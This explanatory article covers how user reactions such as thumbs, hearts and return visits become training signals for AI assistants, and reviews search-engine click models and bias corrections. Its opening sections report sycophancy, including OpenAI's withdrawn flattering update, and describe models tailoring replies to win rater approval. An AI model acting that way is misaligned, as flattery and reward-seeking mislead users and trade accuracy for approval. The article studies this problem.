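# Presentation bias in user feedback and how it can make AI assistants sycophantic

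## How does a user's reaction to a reply become a training signal?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Meta AI and Grok run on large language models, which produce text by predicting it piece by piece. The companies behind them log how people respond to each reply, including whether they click a thumb or heart icon, copy the text, ask for another attempt, or come back the next day. Some companies use these logs to train the assistant or to choose which of two versions to release. The logs are plentiful and cheap to collect, and they come from the people who use the product.

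However, a user's reaction depends on how a reply looks and feels as well as on whether it is right. Presentation bias is the part of a person's response that comes from an item's placement, look or wording rather than its quality. Search engineers encountered it two decades ago when they tried to learn from clicks, because people click the top result partly because it is at the top. The same kind of bias can lead users to react well to flattery, and training an assistant on those reactions can make it sycophantic, meaning inclined to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

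### Training after pretraining

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. After pretraining, it can continue a text but does not reliably answer a question. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company published after withdrawing an update that flattered its users, describes the next two stages. Developers first fine-tune the model on good example replies, written by people or by existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes candidate replies to a prompt and developers score them using a set of reward signals. An update to the model makes the higher-rated replies more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. The signals can cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply, and their relative weights affect how the assistant behaves.

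A training run produces too many replies for people to rate by hand, so developers collect a limited number of human judgments and train a reward model on them. The reward model is a second network, often a language model with a new output layer, that takes in a conversation and a reply and outputs a number predicting human approval. Reinforcement learning then uses that number in place of a human rating.

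With yes-or-no feedback, the usual way to fit a reward model is to minimise the cross-entropy. Let $x$ be the conversation so far, $y$ the reply, and $s$ equal 1 if the user reacted and 0 if not. The model computes a score $u(x,y)$, and the logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns it into a probability. The loss on one example is

$$L = -\left[\,s\log\sigma(u(x,y)) + (1-s)\log\big(1-\sigma(u(x,y))\big)\right].$$

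If the model predicts a 90% chance of a thumbs-up and the user gives one, the loss is about 0.11. If the user does not, the loss is about 2.30. The average loss over many examples is lowest when the predicted probability equals how often users react to replies of that sort. The formula does not include the reply's quality, so if a warm goodbye doubles the rate of hearts, a perfectly fitted reward model predicts twice the probability of a heart for replies with one.

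Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, fitted a reward model this way to heart reactions at Meta. Hearts were so rare that the researchers enriched the training data until 10% of its million examples had one. This inflates the predicted probabilities but in principle doesn't change how the replies are ranked. Only the ranking mattered here, because their training step kept the best of several candidates.

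Paired comparisons call for a different formula. Here someone sees two replies to the same prompt and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, gives each reply a score $r$ and sets the probability that reply $y_1$ beats reply $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

If two replies have equal scores, the formula gives each an even chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring reply a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the reply the person chose. Only the gap matters, so adding 5 to every score on one prompt changes nothing, and scores from different prompts are not comparable. *CharacterFlywheel*, a report on Meta's character chatbots (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), describes an attempt to find hard prompts by looking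 for low average scores. Longer conversations generally scored lower, and the method picked romantic and role-playing prompts four times too often.

Comparison data also holds the question and the person fixed, because one person judges two replies to the same question. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to a single reply and comes only from users who chose to rate it, and the log doesn't record what they would have thought of a different reply.

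Developers can train on user reactions without a reward model. The AI code editor Cursor suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the idea with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$, so the system does best by showing one only when $p$ is above 25%. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, but it still depends directly on the keystroke.

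### The signals and their frequency

An engagement signal is anything a company logs from ordinary users and treats as approval or disapproval. Some signals are deliberate, like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Others are implicit feedback, inferred from behaviour the user didn't intend as a rating, like leaving or returning. Han and colleagues also call heart reactions implicit, although users give them deliberately.

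Two other studies add to the figures from Meta's count of hearts. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined a coding assistant inside Google. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) searched 148,715 multi-turn conversations with ChatGPT for remarks that implied satisfaction or dissatisfaction.

| Signal | Usual reading | How often it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | The reply helped, or it was poor or wrong | 0.6% of turns in Nam and colleagues |
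| Heart reaction | Strong, often emotional approval | About 0.1% of messages in Han and colleagues |
| Wording of the next message | Thanks means satisfaction, a correction means dissatisfaction | About 8% of turns in Nam and colleagues; about 12.8% of conversations in Shi and colleagues |
| Copying the text or keeping an edit | The user found the output usable | No rate in these studies |
| Regenerating the reply | The first attempt fell short | No rate in these studies |
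| Continuing, or time spent | The conversation is engaging | Observable in every conversation |
| Returning on a later day | The product is worth using | Observable for every user |

Deliberate signals are scarce but fairly easy to interpret. Behaviour such as continuing or returning can be observed for every user, but its meaning is much less clear. Nie and colleagues, working on chatbots for entertainment and companionship, treated another message within ten minutes as a sign that the last reply had satisfied the user. In Google's coding assistant, however, a long conversation often meant that something was still broken. Conversations with negative sentiment lasted about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive ones and 4 for neutral ones.

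Return visits are an even less direct signal about any single reply. Han and colleagues found that a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of replies that new users marked with a heart on their first day was associated with 8% higher odds that they were still active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the figure was 5%. These are correlations, and people who already like a product may press more hearts.

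### Sentiment in developers' prompts

The Google study compares implicit and deliberate feedback from the same people. Nam and colleagues sampled 372 professional developers from more than 10,000 users of the company's internal assistant and analysed nine weeks of logs from spring 2025, about 6,300 conversations and 36,000 turns. Their premise was that a follow-up message gives a new instruction and often also shows what the developer thought of the last answer. They used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to rate every prompt after the first in a conversation on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. Pasted error messages tended to be rated negative, so a second pass removed them and scored only the words the developer had written.

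About 7% of turns were labeled negative and 1% positive. The combined 8% is more than 13 times the rate of thumbs ratings, which developers gave on only about 200 turns. Human raters then checked 50 turns per category and agreed with 85% of the negative labels, 75% of the neutral ones and 69% of the positive ones. If those rates hold across the logs, between 6% and 7% of turns were correctly labeled positive or negative, about 11 times the rate of thumbs ratings.

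The imbalance between negative and positive feedback may matter more than the amount of feedback. Nam and colleagues point out that a developer who gets a bad answer has to complain to get a better one, while one who gets a good answer can just move on. Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern among ChatGPT users, with dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in only 5,447. The users who give no feedback therefore include people who were content, people who were indifferent and people who gave up, and a training set that codes silence as a "no" treats them all the same.

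Complaints can become training data. Shi and colleagues used the reply that provoked a complaint as the rejected reply, had GPT-4 summarise what the user seemed to want, and had a model write the preferred reply based on that summary. This produced 20,281 pairs for preference training. However, the user never chose the preferred reply, and GPT-4's judgments of whether users were dissatisfied agreed only moderately with those of human annotators.

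### Noise and bias

User feedback is both noisy and biased, and more data helps only with the noise. *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, a 2006 paper on search engines by Radlinski and Joachims, describes both problems in clicks. Clicks are noisy because people disagree about what is relevant to the same query, and biased because the decision to click depends on a result's position as well as its relevance.

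Suppose users give a thumbs-up to a blunt, correct reply 2% of the time and to a flattering, wrong one 3% of the time. The standard error of a thumbs-up rate $p$ after $n$ showings is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For the blunt reply, this is about 1.4 percentage points after 100 showings, which is too large to reliably show which reply has the higher rate. After a million showings, it is about 0.014 points, and the wrong reply will almost certainly have the higher measured rate, because more data reduces the noise but doesn't correct the bias.

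Nie and colleagues found that individual disagreement between raters averaged out in training, but habits shared by most users did not. Three annotators judged which of two chatbot replies was more engaging. The researchers trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed and another on one randomly chosen judgment per pair. On a test set of unanimous pairs, the first model was right 70.9% of the time and the second 71.0%, compared with 66.8% without this training. The researchers warn that factual work may need stricter agreement. Live users tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and goodnights cluster, and to skip it on an early clarifying question even when the question led to a good answer. A model fitted to those ratings favoured wordy answers over clarifying questions.

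The definition of presentation bias has widened over time. Radlinski and Joachims defined it as the part of a click decision that depends on a result's position rather than its relevance. On their own search engine for scientific papers, users clicked the fifth result for about 5% of queries, but clicked the fiftieth result more often than that when the researchers moved it to first or second place. They also mentioned, as a practical concern, that a misleadingly appealing summary could draw clicks to a worse document. Yue, Roehrig and Patel studied this problem in *Beyond Position Bias* (2010), treating the attractiveness of a result's title and summary as a separate source of presentation bias. For an assistant, the broader definition includes surface features, which are properties of a reply, such as tone, length, formatting or praise, that can change while the factual content stays the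 same.

### Liking a reply and its being correct

Whether a preference for warm replies counts as bias depends on what the company collecting the feedback wants to measure. The preference is useful information if the company wants to know what people enjoy, but it distorts the results if the company wants to know which replies are correct. Nam and colleagues' sentiment score measures developers' annoyance and pleasure, and they caution that a developer may be annoyed by a correct answer he does not understand, or pleased with a plausible one that is subtly wrong.

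Descriptions of sycophancy also differ in what they emphasise. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, called the model "overly flattering or agreeable". A few days later the company widened the description to include validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* emphasises the pursuit of approval, in which a model tailors replies to the quirks of the people judging them instead of improving the replies. OpenAI's wording describes behaviour visible in a transcript, while Georgetown's is closer to a theory of its cause. A model could flatter without any user feedback, because its pretraining text is full of flattery. Feedback is the cause only if agreeable replies draw more approval than equally correct but less agreeable ones, and training acts on the difference.

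### Which companies use these signals

OpenAI has said that it has trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and has compared candidate versions in A/B tests, which give different versions to randomly chosen groups of users. In those tests, it looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. How often users came back was among the measures that counted most, according to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation. OpenAI's statements from 2026 are vaguer. Its *Model Release Notes* record that in January it shortened one model's default thinking time because it had observed that users preferred faster replies, and that the March update to GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow. The notes do not specify whether that feedback was used as a reward in training or only guided the staff.

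In 2025, Meta researchers trained an assistant on predictions of whether users would react with a heart. For the character chatbots in Meta's 2026 report, the main reward came from human annotators. Meta also scored possible training examples by predicting whether a user would continue the conversation or press thumbs-up, and it judged each new version by measuring engagement in week-long A/B tests.

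Among companies that have publicly described training on user reactions, Cursor has gone furthest. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company was training its coding agent on users' responses and could ship a new version as often as every five hours. They call the objective noisy and say that progress is visible only with large batches. In A/B tests, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) has since reported that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI acquired Cursor and trained its Grok 4.5 model alongside Cursor. For the earlier Grok 4.1, xAI had described only an evaluation, in which the model won 64.78% of blind comparisons with its predecessor on live traffic in November 2025.

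## How do click models separate attention, trust and quality?

A user clicks a search result only after looking at it and deciding that it is worth opening. A click model is a set of assumptions, expressed as probabilities, about how these steps produce the clicks in a log. A program can use the model to estimate each result's quality from the clicks. The models below differ mainly in their explanation of why the top result would get more clicks than its quality warrants. Eye-tracking studies of people searching suggested several reasons.

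### Eyes and clicks on a results page

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) asked Cornell University students to answer ten questions using Google. An eye-tracker recorded fixations, the pauses of 200 to 300 milliseconds in which people take in most of what they read. In the first phase, 29 of the 34 students gave usable eye data. They looked at the first and second results almost equally often, but clicked the first far more. Attention fell faster from the third result onwards and dropped again after the fifth or sixth, where students usually had to scroll.

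Google normally puts the better result first, so the students might have been choosing well. To check, the researchers recruited 22 more students, 16 of whom gave usable eye-tracking data, and routed their searches through a proxy server that could reorder Google's results. One group saw Google's own ranking, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole page in reverse order. None of the students suspected the manipulation. Separate judges ranked the results by how promising their summaries looked.

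The counts below cover the pages on which the judges preferred one of the top two results to the other.

| Ranking shown | Better result | Pages | Clicked first only | Clicked second only | Clicked both | Clicked neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's own | First | 36 | 19 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Google's own | Second | 20 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Top two swapped | First | 28 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
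| Top two swapped | Second | 36 | 10 | 7 | 2 | 17 |

Students who clicked only one of the two results chose the better one 34 times out of 36 when it was first, but only 9 times out of 24 when it was second. Radlinski and Joachims later wrote that users in the swapped condition still clicked mostly on the top result when the second was better. The margin there was slim, at 12 clicks to 9 if pages where users clicked both results count for each. The contrast with pages where the top result was better, which split 16 to 2, is stronger evidence.

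The original study concluded that users trust Google's ranking enough for it to affect what they click. A longer 2007 article by Joachims, Granka and colleagues, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, concluded only that position influences clicks, and offered trust as a conjecture. It reported a p-value of 0.003 for the effect of position under each ranking, but all the pages came from a small group of students, so a test that treats the pages as independent probably overstates the certainty.

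A simpler explanation than trust in Google, also consistent with the eye-tracking data, is that some students clicked the top result because they hadn't seen the better one. In the first phase, students who clicked the top result had looked at the second one beforehand only 56.8% of the time.

Students did respond to quality. On the reversed pages they looked further down, and the average position of a clicked result moved from 2.66 to 4.03. However, they also clicked on worse results. The judges had ranked the results on each page from best to worst, and the average rank of the clicked results worsened from 2.10 to 2.45. A click therefore depends partly on what else is on the page, and the same mediocre result can get more clicks when the results around it are worse.

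### The position-based model

The simplest of these models has one number for attention and one for quality. If document $d$ appears in position $k$ for query $q$,

$$P(\text{click}) = \theta_k\,\gamma_{q,d}.$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the probability of examination, the chance that a user looks at the result in position $k$. The other factor, $\gamma_{q,d}$, is the probability that a user who looks at the document finds it relevant. In the model, users click whenever they look at a document and find it relevant. Position bias is the extra clicks that prominent positions get because more people look at them. If 90% of users look at the first position and 30% look at the fifth, a document that half of those who look find relevant gets clicks from 45% of users in the first position and 15% in the fifth.

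The log doesn't record who looked, so engineers have to infer $\theta_k$, which they can do if the same document appears in different positions for the same query. In the example, dividing 45% by 15% cancels the document's relevance and leaves a ratio of 3 between the two attention levels. This method recovers only ratios, because halving every $\theta_k$ and doubling every $\gamma_{q,d}$ predicts the same clicks. Engineers usually assume that everyone looks at the first result, which makes $\gamma_{q,d}$ the click rate the document would have at the top.

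The average click rate in each position is not a reliable measure of attention, as Chapelle and Zhang (2009) explain in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking*. Search engines put better documents near the top, so the average click rate drops further down the page partly because the documents get worse. An engineer who treats the whole decline as lost attention will give too much credit to clicks on low results.

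The model makes the simplifying assumptions that whether a user looks at a result depends only on its position, not on the other results, and that a user who does look judges the document the same way wherever it appears. The models that follow each relax one of these assumptions.

### Trust bias

Trust bias means that users who do look at a highly placed result judge it too favourably because they trust the system that put it there. Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, turned this idea into a formula. Writing $\gamma$ for $\gamma_{q,d}$, their model is

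$$P(\text{click}) = \theta_k\left[\epsilon_k^{+}\,\gamma + \epsilon_k^{-}\,(1-\gamma)\right].$$

The attention term $\theta_k$ is the same as before, but $\gamma$ is now the probability that the document is actually relevant, which may differ from how it looks to the user. The new terms are $\epsilon_k^{+}$, the probability that a user who looks at a relevant result in position $k$ clicks it, and $\epsilon_k^{-}$, the probability that a user who looks at an irrelevant result in that position clicks it. Setting $\epsilon_k^{+}=1$ and $\epsilon_k^{-}=0$ gives the position-based model.

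Multiplying out the brackets gives

$$P(\text{click}) = \theta_k\epsilon_k^{-} + \theta_k(\epsilon_k^{+}-\epsilon_k^{-})\,\gamma.$$

The first term is the click rate of a completely irrelevant result in that position. Dividing by $\theta_k$ removes the effect of attention but leaves $\epsilon_k^{-}$, so a correction for trust bias also needs a subtraction.

Agarwal and colleagues fitted the model to search logs from Gmail, Google Drive and a group of especially active Gmail users, collected over two weeks in May 2018. Each search showed five or six results and allowed at most one click, and the researchers dropped searches without a click. They estimated $\theta$, $\epsilon$ and $\gamma$ with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The first uses the current estimates to calculate how likely it is that the user looked at each result and that the result was relevant.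 The second uses those probabilities to update the estimates. A separate model predicted relevance from features of the query and document, because few private emails appear in searches often enough to have a reliable click rate.

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of results are relevant, that users click 98% of the relevant ones they look at, and that they click irrelevant ones 40% of the time in first position and 5% in third. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a clicked result is relevant is

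$$\frac{\epsilon_k^{+}\gamma}{\epsilon_k^{+}\gamma+\epsilon_k^{-}(1-\gamma)},$$

which comes to 51% in first position and 89% in third. A click on the third result is much better evidence of relevance, even though the user behaved just as sensibly towards relevant results in both places.

The real logs had a similar pattern. The estimates of $\epsilon_k^{+}$ hardly changed with position, while $\epsilon_k^{-}$ was highest at the top and fell further down, most steeply in Drive. Most of the error in the clicks therefore came from users clicking irrelevant results that Google had ranked high, and users seldom skipped a relevant result they had looked at. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated that more people looked at the lower results than the position-based model implied, because the new model attributes some of the top result's advantage to trust instead of attention.

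The improvement in fit was consistent but small. On held-out Gmail searches, the average log-likelihood rose from −0.364 to −0.351, so the model assigned roughly 1.3% more probability to the observed outcome for each result. Fit improved by similar amounts on the other two sets of logs.

The estimates are also hard to interpret separately, because halving $\theta_k$ and doubling both $\epsilon_k^{+}$ and $\epsilon_k^{-}$ leaves every predicted click probability unchanged, as long as no probability goes above 1. Clicks alone therefore can't show whether users miss a relevant result in fifth place because they don't look at it or because they look and pass it over. This rescaling doesn't change the ratio of $\epsilon_k^{-}$ to $\epsilon_k^{+}$, so the finding about irrelevant results at the top is better supported than the finding about relevant results lower down. People searching their own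 mail also tend to know what they are looking for, which may make them unusually good at recognising it.

### Reading from the top

The other assumption of the position-based model is that attention depends only on position. *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models* (Craswell and Taylor, 2008) tested four hypotheses about position bias by altering the live ranking of a major search engine and recording how the clicks changed. One hypothesis was that some users click the first result whatever it is, and another was that attention decays down the page. Neither fitted the data well. The cascade model, in which users read from the top and leave as soon as they find a document that seems good enough, best explained the clicks in the top few positions.

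If $r_i$ is the probability that a user who reaches result $i$ clicks it, the cascade model gives

$$P(\text{click on } i) = r_i\prod_{j<i}(1-r_j).$$

The product is the chance that the user rejected everything above result $i$. With $r_1 = 0.8$, 20% of users reach the second result, but with $r_1 = 0.1$, 90% do. The position-based model would use the same $\theta_2$ in both cases.

Chapelle and Zhang found that when people searched for "myspace" on a British search engine, www.myspace.com got a click 97% of the time in first place and only 11% in second. When it was second, the result above it was usually uk.myspace.com, which was what most British users wanted, so hardly anyone read on. A position model that used the typical difference between first and second place predicted a click rate of only 21% for www.myspace.com in first place.

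In the cascade model, a user who clicks never returns to the results, so the model can't account for a search with two clicks. It also treats every click as a success, although people decide whether to click based on a title and a short summary, before they have seen the page.

### Attraction and satisfaction

Chapelle and Zhang, who worked at Yahoo, extended the cascade model to separate the decision to click from what the user thinks afterwards. Their dynamic Bayesian network follows the user down the page as a chain of hidden events:

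1. The user looks at result $i$ and clicks it with probability $a_i$, its attractiveness.
2. A user who clicks is satisfied by the page with probability $s_i$, and a satisfied user stops searching.
3. A user who is not satisfied, or did not click, goes on to the next result with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise gives up.

(Chapelle and Zhang write $\gamma$ for this last probability, which already stands for relevance above.) A user who looks at result $j$ ends up satisfied with probability $a_js_j$, so the chance of going on to the next one is $\lambda(1-a_js_j)$. Multiplying these chances down the page gives

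$$P(\text{click on } i) = a_i\prod_{j<i}\lambda(1-a_js_j).$$

The cascade model is the special case in which every click satisfies and nobody gives up, so that $s_j=1$ and $\lambda=1$.

In this model, a result's relevance is $a_is_i$, the probability that someone who looks at it ends up satisfied. Suppose a page with a sensational title is clicked by 50% of the people who look at it and satisfies 30% of those who click, while a page with a dull title is clicked by 30% and satisfies 90% of those who click. The sensational page gets more clicks per look, but its relevance is 0.15, compared with 0.27 for the dull one.

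The log doesn't record satisfaction directly, so the model infers it from what users do after a click. With $\lambda=1$, the model implies that users read every result down to their last click and that this click satisfied them. The estimate of $s_i$, before some smoothing, is therefore the share of a result's clicks that were the last of the search. This counts someone who gives up after a bad page as satisfied. The full model allows for people giving up, but uses one value of $\lambda$ for everyone.

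To test the dynamic Bayesian network, Chapelle and Zhang took 58 million British search sessions and looked for pages that had appeared both in first place and lower down. For each page, they hid the sessions where it came first and used the remaining sessions to predict its click rate in first place. The network predicted a rate of 95% for www.myspace.com, for example. Overall, it was more accurate than the cascade model and the position models, and it worked best with $\lambda$ at 0.9.

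The evidence for the satisfaction part is weaker. The researchers ranked results by the model's estimates and compared the rankings with human editors' judgments, using a score that runs up to 1 and rewards good results near the top. Ranking by attractiveness alone scored 0.744. Including satisfaction raised the score to 0.748, which was not a statistically significant difference. The researchers then extended the model to clicks elsewhere on the page, such as the "next" link at the bottom, which suggest that the last page a user visited had not helped. Including satisfaction in this model raised the score from 0.756 to 0.765, which was statistically significant. Clicks seem to contain some information about satisfaction, but mostly when users can visibly show that they are still looking.

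Several findings conflict with the assumption that users read steadily down the page. In the cascade model, a poor result should increase clicks on the one below it, because more users read on. In an experiment covering 44,399 queries, Radlinski and Joachims moved the fiftieth result up the page and found that users were slightly less likely to click a result when the one above it was poor. They suggest that people who saw a very poor result were more likely to stop reading. The dynamic Bayesian network can't represent this either, because its users are never more likely to stop after a worse result.

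Separating attention from relevance is also hard when people type the same search for different purposes. *User browsing models*, a Google paper on search advertising, examined why the click rate of an ad varies with the user's clicks higher up the page. It attributes a substantial part of this variation to relevance, which differs from one search to the next, whereas earlier models attributed all of it to attention. For example, someone who types "jaguar" and clicks an ad for cars is more likely to want the next car ad too, and would be even if every user looked at every ad.

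The layout of results pages has also changed since these experiments. Joachims and colleagues removed the advertisements so that students saw a plain list of links. In *Google the Gatekeeper*, Gleason, Hu and colleagues studied 12 kinds of component that Google now mixes with its links, including extracted answers and shopping ads. The attention figures from 2005 are unlikely to hold on such a page, but the distinction between looking at a result and judging it still applies.

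### One page, four explanations

Suppose 1,000 people see a page with results A, B and C, in that order. A gets 400 clicks, B gets 240 and C gets 144, while 216 people click nothing. Nobody clicks twice.

In the position-based model, if everyone looks at A, 80% look at B and 60% look at C, then dividing each result's click rate by the share of users who look at it gives relevance of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.24, so A is the best result.

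The trust-bias model can use the same attention figures. In this example, people who look at a relevant result always click it, while those who look at an irrelevant one click it 30% of the time in first position, 10% in second and never in third. For A, solving $0.40=\gamma+0.3(1-\gamma)$ gives a relevance $\gamma$ of 0.14. The same calculation gives 0.22 for B and 0.24 for C, which reverses the order of the three results.

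In the cascade model, 600 people go past A, and 240 of them (40%) click B. The other 360 reach C, and 144 of them (also 40%) click it. All three results are equally good.

For the dynamic Bayesian network, assume that $\lambda$ is 0.9 and that every click satisfied the user, since nobody clicked twice. Of the 600 people who don't click A, 540 go on to B and 240 click it, so B's relevance is 240/540, or 0.44. Of the 300 who then skip B, 270 go on to C, and their clicks give C a relevance of 0.53.

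| Model | Relevance of A | Relevance of B | Relevance of C | Predicted click rate for C in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position-based | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 24% |
| Trust-bias | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 47% |
| Cascade | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 40% |
| Dynamic Bayesian network | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 53% |

All four models reproduce the clicks exactly, so moving C to the top would help to choose between them, but a larger log of the same page would not. After 1,000 searches with C in first place, the standard error of its click rate would be about 1.6 percentage points, small enough to tell the four predictions apart. Craswell and Taylor altered a live ranking for the same reason. But the experiment tests each model only with the values assumed here, and the trust-bias model has enough free parameters to match many outcomes.

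The position-based and trust-bias models both give C a value of 0.24, but they predict different results for it at the top. In the trust-bias model, nearly half of C's clicks there would come from people for whom it was irrelevant.

### Attractive titles and results that stand out

Search engines often print words from the query in bold, which can make one title more eye-catching than another for reasons that have little to do with the page. Yue and colleagues studied this at Google and found substantial evidence that results with more attractive titles drew extra clicks. According to Greg Linden's blog post *Google on presentation bias in search* (2010), the researchers ran A/B tests to see how bolding words in titles and summaries changed click rates. Bolding doesn't change the page, so a difference in clicks between the two versions can't come from the page's quality.

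Linden also highlighted the finding that the last result on a page gets more clicks than a steady decline in attention would predict, because people often jump to the bottom. His team at Amazon had noticed the same thing and then taken over the space at the bottom of most pages.

Observational data suggest that other features also attract clicks. The book Search User Interfaces summarises an analysis of 10,000 pairs of results in which the lower result got more clicks than the one above it. The lower result more often had a summary where the upper one had none, a title with more of the query's words, or a shorter web address. This is weaker evidence than the bolding tests provide, because a title that matches the query may well belong to a better page.

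A result can also attract clicks by looking different from its neighbours. Sarvi, Vardasbi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Outlier Bias on User Clicks*, showed 40 people imitation search pages from the Dutch online shop Bol.com. The product of interest was always in fourth place, and the researchers changed only the products around it to make it blend in or stand out in features such as price, discount tag or star rating. For one of the two queries, its click rate was 94% when it stood out and 17% when it didn't. For the other, the rates were 88% and 9%. The gap was much smaller in the shop's real logs, where products that stood out had a click rate of 14.2%, compared with 9.8% for the others on the same pages. Some of this may be good judgement, since a cheap product among expensive ones is both more noticeable and a better buy.

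Familiar names can have a similar effect. Chapelle and Zhang found that their model's preferences differed from those of human editors on 20% of pairs. For the query "travel insurance", users tended to click well-known insurers that sold only a little travel cover, while the editors considered smaller specialist firms more relevant.

Shuffling the results doesn't remove these effects, because a bold title or a famous name moves with the result. In the position-based model, the extra clicks raise the estimate of $\gamma$ and can't be distinguished from clicks caused by relevance. The dynamic Bayesian network can assign them to attractiveness instead, but only if disappointed users come back to the results page and click something else.

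## How does search research correct for these biases, and how well does it work?

Search engines use click models to turn logged clicks into estimates of relevance, then train a new ranker on those estimates. Researchers call this unbiased learning to rank. The standard method gives extra weight to clicks in positions few people look at.

### Inverse propensity scoring

In the position-based model, a result in position $k$ gets a click with probability $\theta_k\gamma$, the chance that the user looks at it times its relevance. Let $c$ be 1 if the user clicks and 0 if not. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) replaces $c$ with $c/\theta_k$, which on average equals the relevance:

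$$E\left[\frac{c}{\theta_k}\right] = \frac{\theta_k\gamma}{\theta_k} = \gamma.$$

The propensity, here $\theta_k$, is the probability that a document's quality can affect the feedback. If 30% of users look at the fifth result, each click there counts as 3.33 clicks, so 15 clicks per 100 showings become 50, the number the document would get if everyone looked.

Engineers score a new ranking by multiplying each corrected click by a weight based on where the new ranking would place the clicked document, then adding up the results. A common weight is $1/\log_2(\text{rank}+1)$, which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. The same sum with true relevance in place of clicks is called discounted cumulative gain (DCG).

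Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, list three conditions for IPS to be unbiased: the click model must be right, the engineers must know the propensities, and no propensity can be zero. For the second condition, knowing the ratios between propensities is enough, because halving every propensity doubles every weight and leaves the ranking unchanged. The third condition rules out results that nobody saw, such as documents the old search engine never displayed, because they have no clicks to reweight.

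### Estimating the propensities

The most direct way to measure attention is to experiment on live users. Agarwal and colleagues describe several versions. Engineers can shuffle the top results at random. Every position then holds documents of the same average quality, so differences in click rates reflect attention. This gives some users a bad page, so a less disruptive version swaps only the first result with the one in position $k$. Another swaps neighbouring results to estimate the ratio of attention between each pair of positions, then multiplies the ratios. If second place gets 60% of the attention of first place, and third gets 70% of the attention of second, then third gets 42% of the attention of first.

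A company that has already run several rankers, for instance in A/B tests, can skip the experiment and compare how often users clicked the same document when the rankers put it in different positions. But the document's relevance may have changed along with its position. If a ranker moved a page up on a day when the news made it more relevant, the company would wrongly attribute the clicks gained from relevance to position.

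The remaining option is to estimate relevance and attention together from ordinary logs. The dual learning algorithm, for example, reweights clicks by its current propensities to train a ranker, then reweights them by the ranker's relevance estimates to update the propensities, so errors in one can carry over into the other. It is somewhat reassuring that Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, got similar results from one joint method and three methods that compared positions in the logs of Baidu, the Chinese search engine. All four showed attention falling steeply from the top of the page.

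### Rare clicks, clipping and doubly robust estimates

IPS can make an estimate depend on very few clicks. For a single showing, the variance of $c/\theta_k$ is $\gamma/\theta_k-\gamma^2$, which grows without limit as $\theta_k$ approaches zero. For a document with a relevance of 0.5, the standard error after 1,000 showings is about 0.02 in a position that 90% of users look at and 0.22 in one that 1% look at. The second estimate is less precise because it rests on about five clicks that each count as 100.

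Clipping reduces the variance by setting a minimum propensity, which is 0.1 in the work of Hager and colleagues. Each of the five clicks then counts as 10, and the standard error falls to 0.02. But the estimate now averages 0.05 instead of 0.5, so the document looks far worse than it is. In *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, Oosterhuis (2022) finds it surprising that most researchers emphasise their unbiased estimators and then use clipped, biased versions in their experiments. Some researchers lower the minimum as the log grows, so that the bias disappears with enough data.

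Doubly robust estimators start from a separate model's prediction of relevance, $\hat\gamma$, and use the logged feedback to correct it. In their usual form, they need a log of which cases someone observed. If $o$ is 1 for an observed case and 0 otherwise, $r$ is the outcome and $p$ is the propensity, the estimate is

$$\hat\gamma + \frac{o\,(r-\hat\gamma)}{p}.$$

The estimate is unbiased if either the predictions or the propensities are right. If the predictions are right, the errors $r-\hat\gamma$ average zero, whatever the weights. If the propensities are right, the weighted errors cancel any mistake in the predictions.

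Click logs don't record $o$, because nobody knows who looked. The nearest substitute compares each click with the expected click rate, $\theta_k\hat\gamma$, but then

$$\hat\gamma + \frac{c-\theta_k\hat\gamma}{\theta_k} = \frac{c}{\theta_k},$$

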